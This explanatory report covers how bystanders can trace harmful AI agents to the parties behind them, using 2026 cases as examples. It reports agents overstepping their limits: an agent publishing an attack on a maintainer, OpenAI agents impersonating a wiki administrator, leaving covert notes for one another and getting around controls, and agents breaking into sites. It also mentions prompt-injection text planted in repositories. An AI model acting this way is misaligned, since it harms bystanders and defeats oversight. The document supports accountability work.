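# Attribution and reporting routes for bystanders harmed by anonymous AI agents

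## Who stands behind an AI agent and why a bystander cannot see it

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. A chatbot returns text to the person who asked for it. An agent receives a goal and then works in a loop: it takes a step, reads what came back and settles on the next step, and any of those steps may land on somebody else's website, inbox or server. OpenAI has said that its agents affected dozens of third parties by getting around security controls or causing other problems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*

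Bystanders are people and organisations affected by an agent that they neither run nor use. When something goes wrong, they, unlike a paying customer, have to ask whose agent it was. Attribution is the attempt to link an observed action to a model, to an account with the company that serves the model, or to the person or organisation that set the agent running. Without it, bystanders do not know where to send a complaint, and the company that trained the model may never learn how the model behaved.

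Suppose a volunteer runs a small, publicly editable wiki about the birds of her county. One Monday she finds three hundred new pages containing hospital spending figures and short notes addressed to nobody she knows. The accounts that posted them have names such as DataHelper and DataHelper2. Her server log records the minute of each edit and a network address that belongs to a large cloud company. She deletes the pages, but more appear by evening.

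The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes a very similar case from 2026, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a volunteer-edited programming site. Forkast reported that the administrator deleted roughly 100 pages a day for six weeks, while the agents created about 400.

### The chain from developer to platform

A chain of companies, people and software is behind the edits on the bird wiki. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The vendor is the company that serves the model to paying accounts and logs the calls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both jobs for their own models, whereas inference providers such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that other organisations trained. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and controls its instructions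 and tools. The chain can be longer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) mentions a company that runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to a user of its own.

The operator works through a harness, the software around the model that runs the agent's loop, tools and memory. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that appeared in November 2025, is simple and doesn't need a data centre. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* breaks it down into a collection of system prompts (standing instructions, kept in seven text files), a connector that links the model to services such as email and Slack, and a timer that lets the agent start work on its own schedule.

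The last party is the platform, the service on which the agent acts. The owner of the bird wiki is both platform and bystander, and because she runs the server, she can read its log. Someone whom an agent insults on a social network is worse off because he can see the post but not the sign-up details and addresses, which the network keeps.

| Party | What it can record | What it cannot see from its own records |
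|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model; calls to the model, where it is also the vendor | Use of the model through another vendor or on a private machine |
| Vendor | Input, output, time, session and account for each model call | What the harness did with the output; the agent's tools; any rewriting of text before the call |
| Operator, through the harness | Instructions, credentials, tool calls and their results, if the harness keeps them | Harm that shows up only on the other side |
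| Platform | The action, the platform account, network addresses, request headers | The model call, the vendor account, the operator's instructions |
| Bystander | The message, edit or damage, and the time; server logs, if the server is the bystander's own | Nearly everything else |

The vendor's row follows *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that a vendor keeps such a log for a limited time. This is a modeling assumption, not a finding about what any given company stores. If a vendor discards its logs after a week, a bystander who needs a month to find the right vendor will find the logs gone.

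The number of parties who build and run an AI agent varies by product. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. OpenAI controls ChatGPT Agent's model and the software around it, runs the agent on a hosted virtual computer, and can see how people use it. At the other end of the range, HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot and its customer each contribute to the finished agent, neither fully sees what the other put in, and the underlying model comes from OpenAI.

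### The action on one side, the model call on the other

When an agent edits the bird wiki, the harness, which runs on the operator's machine, fetches a page and copies its text into a request to the model. The vendor's servers return what is in effect an instruction to create a page with a given title and text, and the vendor logs the request and answer under the operator's account. The harness carries out the instruction, and the wiki's server records a new page. The wiki's owner can see the text and the time of the edit but has nothing that leads to the account. The vendor can link the text to the account, though it cannot independently confirm that the edit was made. Only the harness handled both the exchange with the model and the edit to the wiki, and the operator controls the harness.

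Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Perfect vendor logs would not close the gap, because the vendor still needs to be told which of its many simultaneous sessions to look at, and the bystander does not know which vendor to tell. The bystander's and the vendor's records do share some text and a time. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose a protocol of planting distinctive content where the agent will read it and asking vendors to search for it.

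In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. Separately, OpenAI noticed anomalous activity inside one of its own evaluations. The attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations were connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The circumstances were favourable, since OpenAI was the developer, vendor and operator, and the victim had a security team. The owner of a bird wiki who is dealing with an unknown operator, a rented model and a home computer has none of these advantages.

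### Four things one might want to know

"Who did this?" covers several questions, and an answer to one of them need not help with the next.

It helps a bystander to know even that an agent, rather than a person, acted. Scott Shambaugh, the target of a hostile blog post by an agent called MJ Rathbun, wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had recognised the author as an agent and so did not take the post for the work of an obsessive human who might wish him physical harm. A bystander who knows which model the agent used also knows which developer could study the behaviour and perhaps correct it for everyone. They still cannot tell who was using the model, because many accounts call the same one.

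Once a vendor has found the account involved, it can quickly warn the holder, slow or suspend the account, and preserve evidence. But the account alone may not show which agent was involved, since one operator may run many at once. Chan and colleagues stress that separate instances of a system (roughly, separate sessions) can behave differently because of their instructions, a malfunction or a hijacking. The vendor therefore also needs to identify the session to explain the event as well as stop it.

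The last step is to identify the person behind the account. Only then can a bystander ask what the instructions were or claim damages. The account may belong to a company with hundreds of staff, or the person using it may have stolen the credentials. People tend to underrate this step because an account has a name and a payment card attached, which seem to identify the user.

A Wikipedia dispute from early 2026 shows how far apart the first and the last of these findings can lie. In *The Interrogation* (2026), a blog post that the agent itself wrote, there was no doubt among the editors that they were dealing with an AI system. They wanted to know whether a man named Bryan had directed its edits. One editor asked the agent for Bryan's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which it declined to give, and then emailed the address behind the Wikipedia account to ask "Is this Bryan?" He got no reply.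 An administrator finally blocked the account even from its own talk page, which stopped the posts and left the question open. (The agent's own telling is the only evidence for the exchange used here, and one should read it with that in mind.)

### Where the anonymity comes from

Several ordinary features of the internet and the AI market together hide an agent's operator, each removing a different piece of the information that could identify them.

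Open sign-up is the most familiar reason a bystander cannot see who is behind an agent. A wiki that lets anyone edit has little reason to check who its editors are. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half of the accounts involved on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, and Forkast puts the number of self-given agent names at more than 3,700. The names were a useful hint but not proof, because anyone can type them. Chan and colleagues make the same point about requests to a service that include an AI system's name. An unchecked account prevents a bystander from identifying the person behind an agent, but not from working out that an agent was active, and a careless name may even reveal the vendor.

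A similar weakness affects access keys, the strings of characters that let a program use an account. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) described how agents sent tens of thousands of requests to a single news address at Vanderbilt University, writing their queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. Anyone who copies such a key can act under its owner's name. Operators of OpenClaw have made the same mistake on a larger scale. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a security tester, Jamieson O'Reilly, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, and that a badly configured page gives a visitor every credential the agent uses. An investigation that traces an agent to an account may therefore not have found the person behind it.

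When an agent appears human, a bystander cannot establish even that an agent acted. Often an agent passes as human simply because nobody discloses that it is an AI. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI system. Six of the 30 identify themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers and connect from residential or local addresses, so they look like a person at home. If an agent logs in with a real subscriber's password and provides no identifying metadata, a website cannot tell it from a malicious bot, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the recipient of an email an agent sends for its user may also have no idea that a machine is involved.

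Outsiders then rely on small clues. The software developer Simon Willison thought a GitHub account was an agent partly because its profile had a "suspicious" row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, the mascots of the OpenClaw scene (Willison, 2026). The clue worked in this case, but operators can remove it by leaving out the emoji.

A visitor's machine cannot easily avoid leaving a network address, but many customers share the large clouds. The address in the bird wiki's log leads the volunteer only to the cloud company, which knows who rented the machine at that minute. The DseWiki logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many others. According to Forkast, the agents also came through Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean and Tor, a network that hides a user's address behind a series of relays. Shared addresses therefore keep a bystander from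 identifying the account or the person, though they may strengthen the suspicion that the visitor was a program rather than a human. Developers could make the addresses far more informative by publishing which ones their agents use. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents have stable, published address ranges and browser identification.

The private harness matters more than any of this because it hides the only place where an action can be matched to a model call. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer. When the agent of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, began to delete her email in bulk in February 2026, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, Krebs on Security recounts. A bystander without access to that computer could not have stopped it at all. Nor can a bystander trace what an agent does to a vendor account when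 the harness is private. The operator's instructions are hidden too, so even an outsider who finds the right person cannot check whether that person ordered the harm. The computer's owner may also be the wrong suspect, because an attack on the coding assistant Cline installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the web for installations of Cairn, an open-source harness popular with hackers, that their operators had accidentally left exposed. In October 2026, he could watch a campaign against more than 1,200 websites through one of them and see the instructions behind it, according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. The owners of those websites could have seen only the break-in attempts in their own server logs. Even Fagerland's view was incomplete,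 since the report identifies the operator only as Chinese-speaking and says the campaign "appeared to be using" a mixture of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Mixing models from different developers is a further cause of anonymity because it obscures which model was involved. Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let users choose among models from different providers, so the product's name does not establish whose model was used. One agent can also divide a job between several models. Amazon's cloud division described an attacker who broke into more than 600 security appliances with the help of several commercial AI services. One served as the main planner and toolmaker, and a second gave advice when the attacker was trying to move about inside a particular network. A search of either vendor's logs would have revealed only part of the attack, perhaps a part that looked harmless.

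With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, there may be no vendor. If the operator runs the model on their own machine, no outside company logs the call, so there is no vendor account to identify. (If an inference provider hosts the model, that provider has accounts and can keep logs.) Chocron and colleagues put self-run models outside the scope of their work. They argue that the omission matters little because even criminals prefer hosted models for their convenience and strength. They cite an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 together against Mexican government bodies. The argument is plausible, but the cases support it less than they appear to, because a vendor can discover and publish records of attacks made through its service. Attacks with self-run models leave no such records,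 so one would expect to hear less about them however common they were.

### The comparison with human attackers

A sceptic may doubt that agents need anything new. Human attackers also rent cloud machines, steal passwords and pose as other people, and investigators have always had to identify them through logs, payments and court orders.

Chocron and colleagues concede that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, because they act through the same accounts and networks and leave the same kinds of traces. They consider existing methods good enough for a single incident. One might go further than they do, since the planning of an agent on a hosted model passes through a vendor's servers step by step, whereas a human burglar's planning leaves no record with a third party. They say the change is that agents act at machine speed across many systems and can do harm that no operator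 intended.

The evidence offered for the first claim is mostly analogy. Submissions to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US agency that processes the entries handled nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. This shows that volume can overwhelm case-by-case work, but the figures don't measure incidents with agents. The campaign that Fagerland watched is better evidence, though it also suggests that "speed" is not quite the right word, since a successful break-in took around 23 hours. But the operator had written fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and the whole campaign used about US$5,000 worth of model calls. One person could start more than a thousand attempts and leave them unattended, whereas anyone who wants to trace them has to work through each victim's records.

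The claim about intent seems the stronger of the two. The paper's examples include an agent that monitors prices and, because it is badly configured, overwhelms another company's service with requests. Another agent, tasked with keeping customers, discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. In one real case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. The Australian government complained that OpenAI took almost three months to notify it. Unlike a human intruder, an operator may not know what his agent has done, so he neither comes forward nor covers his tracks. He would quite possibly switch the agent off within the hour if a message reached him, but the bystander has no address to write to. The sceptic is largely right about operators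 who do want to hide and who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, because investigators must then rely on the same traces that human attackers have always left.

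## What outsiders have traced for themselves: two cases of 2026

In two cases from 2026, outsiders tried to find out who was behind AI agents using only the traces the agents left in public. In February, a volunteer programmer tried to learn whose agent had written an attack on him. The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and the programmer did not name a model in his account. In August, four researchers came across thousands of messages on a neglected German wiki and concluded that the agents behind them belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed this the day after the researchers published.

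### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which includes reviewing code changes that strangers propose. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a request marked "Good first issue". Shambaugh explained on his blog, The Shamblog, that he had found the improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change would have. The project also requires a human to take part in any new contribution. Shambaugh believed the account was an AI agent and closed the proposal.

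Willison recounts that the agent replied in the same discussion with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and told him that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. The post was about 1,100 words long. The agent later apologized, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

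By then he could see the GitHub account, its public activity, and a website signed "MJ Rathbun". He could tell that the agent ran on OpenClaw, but that harness works with many models, so knowing this didn't identify a developer. He therefore publicly asked the operator which model the agent used and what was in its SOUL.md, the plain-text file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character and principles. Because the agent can rewrite this file, he later asked for the file's history too.

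Operators could write to him anonymously. To keep out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts (The Shamblog gives the procedure). Other bystanders could easily copy this test, which shows that the writer controls the account, but not who the writer is or whether they were paying attention that night.

Nobody answered at first, so Shambaugh turned to the account's public record. He had asked readers for statistics on its activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet that showed how to compile them. With a fuller set of data, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. He also charted the activity by time of day, which can reveal a person's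 time zone. This didn't help, because the agent replied to other people so often that the chart mostly reflected when American users were awake.

Shambaugh considered the 59 hours of activity good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity is good evidence that software was writing the text, since nobody writes at regular intervals for two and a half days without sleep. But it is much weaker evidence that nobody was directing the agent, because a single message from the operator during the first eight hours would have left the same pattern on GitHub.

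The agent's own explanations did not help either. In one comment, it wrote that after the incident its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. In the same comment, it gave its own name, "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", as the name of whoever had deployed it. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against giving it much weight.

Other people meanwhile added to the evidence and contaminated some of it. Ars Technica published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Readers of his blog reported that visitors had filled the agent's code repositories with text meant to hijack the agent or make Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue. Strangers' instructions may therefore have influenced anything MJ Rathbun did after the story spread, and only its earlier activity is reasonably free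 of their influence.

### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, which The Shamblog quotes at length. The operator described MJ Rathbun as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of reach. The operator told it to set its own reminders, look for bugs, propose fixes and answer comments, and to blog about its work so that the operator could follow along without getting messages.

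The operator claimed to have given very little guidance beyond this, mostly replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the usual answer was something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints about the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally. The statement denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. (One clause, as posted, has the operator admit "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" has dropped out, but it is an unlucky place for a typing error.)

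The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. If one of those providers had searched its logs for Shambaugh, it might have found only harmless coding work. A developer who wanted to study the behaviour would need to know which model was in use when the agent wrote the post, and the operator's own records were the obvious place to look.

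The operator also did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator said the agent had sent messages about the negative reaction, so a lack of awareness cannot explain all six days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. The account then became inactive.

He had also found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but kept them to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt. This seems right, because amateur tracing can easily lead a crowd to target the wrong person, and the operator's name would not have revealed which model had written the post.

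### Whether a person had steered it

Some readers doubted from the beginning that the agent had acted on its own. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but pointed out that an operator can just as easily order it and remain in full control. In a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), a short notice on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Daniel Feenberg objected that we cannot know the agent was autonomous unless we see the prompt.

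Shambaugh considered three explanations. He thought it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% likely that the operator ordered it or watched it happen and approved, and 5% likely that there was no agent and a human wrote the post or manually prompted a chatbot to write it.

He argues for the first explanation by pointing out that the agent researched him and produced posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have. The posts had the usual marks of machine writing and contained obviously invented facts. The operator's statement reads differently. It has spelling mistakes and a wandering argument, and its apostrophes are of another type, as if someone had pasted it in from a word processor. The copy of SOUL.md in the statement matches one that the agent had posted, except that the agent's copy lacks the last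 several lines.

The file gives some support. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down when it is right and to champion free speech. It contains no order to harm anyone, and one of its rules forbids being an asshole. Shambaugh could not tell whether the operator had written the combative lines or the agent had added them while editing its own file, and the operator claimed not to know when two of them had appeared. The 75% covers both possibilities.

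But the operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole statement, including the file. Outsiders have no log of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, and the operator could have sent it messages at any time during the 59 hours. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story taking off. That would give a hoaxer a reason to want attention, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists created it. In support of the 5%, he notes that nothing like this had happened before. He also cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

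Most of the evidence for autonomy is evidence against a human author. It does little to show whether the agent acted on its own or on a one-line order, because it would write at the same speed and in the same style either way. On that question, Shambaugh had the operator's word, the agent's comments and a file that the operator could edit. He also reasoned that a troll would probably not have had the agent apologise or limited its attacks to one person. One can therefore be fairly confident in the 5% for a human author, but much less so in the 75–20 split between the other two explanations. Feenberg was right to demand the prompt, which public traces could not have supplied.

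### Thousands of notes on a German wiki

The second investigation began without a complaint. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and colleagues Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the open web for other agents. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked the language model Kimi K3 to list kinds of software where an agent might be able to leave text, then probed each kind with a script. The list included early wikis, and in late August they found DseWiki, a largely dormant site for German-speaking programmers.

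Willison gives the main dates from the researchers' report, published on 4 September. On 11 May, agents posted test links on a practice page at UseModWiki. Lists of links began to appear on DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed them on 2 June and started cleaning up. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. Three days into that week, an agent warned that somebody appeared to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began making backup copies with titles starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from one more flurry on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

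The agents were leaving notes for one another. According to the researchers' reconstruction, summarised in the news agency dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, the agents had to research facts on the web in several rounds, with far less time from the second round on, and some received questions that others had already answered. Answers left on the wiki were therefore useful to other agents. The agents also tried to predict which questions would come next. Some posed as one of the site's administrators, under a user name almost identical to his.

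Press reports differ on how much the agents posted, mainly because they count different things. Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 counts only edits on DseWiki. In a wider analysis, the researchers found about 18,000 posts across several public wikis, as Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki* explains. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) and dpa-AFX attribute all 18,000 to DseWiki, apparently by mistake.

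The durations can be reconciled similarly. The first link lists and the last flurry are just under six weeks apart, which matches the period Ars Technica gives. The "two months" in other reports fits better if the count starts with the test links of 11 May. The 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves average four or five posts each, but they are not a count of agents, because an agent may have used several names or shared one with others.

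### Grading the clues that pointed to OpenAI

The researchers worked from the wiki's pages and public server logs, without access to OpenAI's transcripts. Four clues led them to the company, though these vary considerably in strength as evidence.

The most obvious clue was the user names that referred to OpenAI. Such names are easy to fake, and the agents themselves copied the administrator's user name. Names can also mislead without anyone intending to deceive, because an agent that a paying customer runs on an OpenAI model might call itself an OpenAI researcher, and so might another company's model that had learned to do so from its training text. The names alone are weak evidence of who was responsible, though the repeated pattern suggests that many of the accounts had a common source.

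The network addresses are harder to fake. A web server sends its replies to the address that a request came from, so anyone browsing and editing from Microsoft's Azure cloud must have or control a machine there. But anybody with a payment card can rent one. Centrum.cz reports that 98.5% of the suspicious edits came from Azure. If everyone counted the same edits, the visits through Amazon, DigitalOcean and Tor that other reports mention would have to fit into the remaining 1.5%. This concentration is good evidence of a single source, because one large customer is a more likely explanation than many unconnected users. But the addresses don't identify the customer, so they are poor evidence that it was OpenAI.

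The type of work also helps narrow down who ran the agents. Someone testing or training a model has reason to set a large number of agents on the same obscure statistical questions against the clock, while a company that pays for agents has little reason to. This helps with a question the names and addresses leave open, which is whether OpenAI was running the agents or had only supplied the model to someone else. It doesn't settle the question, because universities, government institutes and specialist firms also test OpenAI's models. A forger would have to produce thousands of messages that consistently looked like the work of agents sharing a task, which is a lot of work, though less than it used to be for someone with their own agents. One might call the evidence moderate, because it is fairly useful for identifying the kind of operator but not much help in naming the operator.

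The logs also contained visits to DseWiki from addresses that the researchers linked to OpenAI. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays the first Reuters report, OpenAI employees visited after the activity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes that they visited "right before all activity ceased". Both accounts could be right if the visits came after most of the edits but before the last ones.

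This is the strongest of the four clues, because an outsider could fake it only by sending traffic from inside OpenAI's network and because it is the only one that did not come from the agents' own activity. The visitor could still have been one of the automated crawlers that AI companies routinely send across the web, and that possibility has to be ruled out because a crawler's visit would not be evidence. If a person at OpenAI did open a forgotten German wiki months before the story was public, they must have had a reason to look. The agents went silent after the visit, which suggests that the visitor could switch them off, but the timing might also be a coincidence if the test was due to end that day anyway.

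One prankster with a rented Azure machine and a few agents could have supplied the names, the addresses and the tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated witnesses. A prank is implausible mostly because the prankster would have had no motive. He would have had to spend weeks filling a site that hardly anyone reads, and then tell nobody. Together with the visits, this evidence made a strong case against OpenAI before the company had confirmed anything.

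The clues led to a company but did not identify the model, the account or the people who had set the task. The owner of the bird wiki could gather the same four kinds of clue from her pages and server log, though it would be best to check the log soon, before old entries are overwritten. She would also need luck, because her best evidence would be a visit that the responsible company did not need to make.

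### Sites found by matching text

The researchers published their data with the report, and other people started searching at once. Willison converted the data into a database that anyone could query. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

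Five days after the report, six individuals or groups had results that Reuters could review. Satter and Seetharaman describe the investigators' methods in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Many searched other sites for strings of data that also appeared on DseWiki and dated from around the same time. Some matched identical or similar user names. Others looked for attempts to answer the same questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. In some cases the investigators could also trace the activity to Azure addresses.

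Most of them arrived at a core set of wikis, sites for storing text, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. The rest arrived at sites few people would think to check, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, some wikis about games, and a twenty-year-old hobby site about text-editing software. None of the obscure sites' owners answered Reuters, so it is unclear whether they had noticed anything.

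| Who counted | Further sites |
|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, software developer | At least 10 |
| Reports in Fortune | 12 |
| Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord | At least 14 in all |
| Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI | 18 |
| Von Arx's group | 23 "credible finds", of which its report had added 10 by 10 September |

The investigators had no common list and no common standard for what counts as a find. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to put the number above ten, which is the most reliable figure. Axios reports that most of the Swarmchasers' finds consist of a handful of posts and that much of the material has not been independently confirmed.

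A long, peculiar string that appears on two sites in the same week is strong evidence that the posts have a common origin, because it is very unlikely to arise twice by chance. Shared questions are weaker evidence, since two organisations that test their models on the same questions will produce the same searches. Short user names are weaker still. The data became public on 4 September, and since then anyone could have pasted the agents' phrases into a wiki as a joke, so a find is now convincing only if a server log or an archived copy places it before that day.

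The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but could not see who was running them, so even a perfect match only linked one site to another. A site could be tied to a company only through DseWiki, and an error in attributing DseWiki would have carried over to every site on the list. This probably explains why the press accounts seem to disagree. Reuters describes the further sites as the work of OpenAI's agents, whereas Axios reports that nobody has yet traced most of the Swarmchasers' new sites to any company.

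The method also finds only agents that resemble the ones already known, which have strange names and tend to leave notes in public. An agent that behaved differently or deleted its traces would not appear in any of these counts. Von Arx herself warned that all the estimates were incomplete.

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. It had checked its own systems to see whether agents had affected them. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the news came from Wikimedia and not from OpenAI. According to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), the agents made only test edits that were not publicly visible, and the attack on the note-taking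 tool failed.

Wikimedia also thinks that the requests may have led to an outage in May. This is harder to establish than the source of an edit, which has an author and a time that one can look up, because one has to show that the servers would have coped without the requests from OpenAI's agents. The foundation had observed in 2025 that bots were responsible for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, so those agents would have been one load among many.

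### What OpenAI confirmed and what it disputed

Before the DseWiki report came out, OpenAI declined to comment on findings it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for a copy. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that on Saturday, 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged in a post on X that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". So in this case OpenAI both developed the model and operated the agents. The outside evidence had made this likely but could not prove it.

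OpenAI confirmed little else, and it did not comment on details such as the impersonated administrator, according to dpa-AFX. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette* calls it curious that the phrase "several internet sites" is broader than what the researchers had reported. When Satter and Seetharaman later asked how many sites there were, OpenAI did not answer directly, but said its review had so far identified nothing that matched the Hugging Face intrusion in severity or scale. Even if that is true, there could have been many smaller incidents.

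OpenAI disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, after Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London had called the activity a hacking attempt. The dispute is partly about definitions, since the agents used a public editing function, but in ways that OpenAI had meant to prevent. Satter and Seetharaman write that the behaviour falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam. OpenAI also maintained that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. Willison observes that the two periods overlap, but this does not show a connection.

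The sharpest disagreement is over what OpenAI knew and when. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the incident weeks before the report. Four people told Reuters that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison calls this a narrow denial, and it is, because it does not rule out resistance from people outside the legal team.

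Mowshowitz goes further than Reuters' sources and infers from the visits that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack. If he has the timing right, somebody there did. But the server log cannot show whether one employee looked at a page and stopped a test, or management understood what had happened and decided to conceal it. OpenAI says it treated the episode as "misalignment", meaning model behaviour that its developers did not intend, and so as a subject for research papers rather than a security incident to announce. It conceded that this practice had to change and promised a disclosure framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. CTech noted that the company had still not explained what it had known about the agents' behaviour or why it had waited for the report before discussing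 it.

Outsiders have been unable to explain how so many agents came to choose the same obscure wiki. Willison guesses that the agents were in training and that the training rewarded runs that happened to use DseWiki, so later agents started out with some knowledge of where to look. If so, the habit was part of the model and not just of one test. The wiki's pages are equally consistent with the more ordinary explanation that agents searched for a suitable site and kept finding the same one. OpenAI's training records and transcripts could probably settle the question.

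## Identifiers that lead from an agent to a responsible person

The people who traced the DseWiki agents relied on user names, network addresses and some lucky visits, because nothing in the messages led reliably to OpenAI. An agent identifier could have spared them most of that work. It is a label on an agent, or on one of its runs, that others can use to learn about the agent or reach whoever is responsible for it.

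Three proposals differ on who would keep the link between the label and the person. Chan and colleagues assign this job to the vendor, participants in an August 2026 workshop assign it to an independent registry, and a draft internet protocol assigns it to the platform that enrolled the agent. The choice matters to bystanders because they have to persuade whoever keeps the link.

### A label for each running instance

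An aircraft's tail number identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Chan and colleagues want a similar identifier for AI systems. They would number each instance, roughly one user's session with a system, rather than the model, whose name covers millions of sessions. Someone who opens one conversation with a chatbot about warblers and another about gulls has two instances. Asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer creates another, because the conversation can then continue in two directions.

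An ID in this sense has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any information the ID contains or links to, such as test results, the system prompt or even the user's identity. For a basic ID, Chan and colleagues suggest only the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They think an ID should include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. A bystander who reads a basic ID would learn which system acted, and the vendor could use the identifier to find the session, but the bystander would not learn who the user was.

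The service an agent uses would receive the ID with the agent's request, as would any other agent it deals with. Auditors and regulators would get it from one of these parties or from records. The owner of the bird wiki would receive the ID directly because she runs the service. In Shambaugh's case, GitHub would have received MJ Rathbun's ID, and he would have needed GitHub to show it to him.

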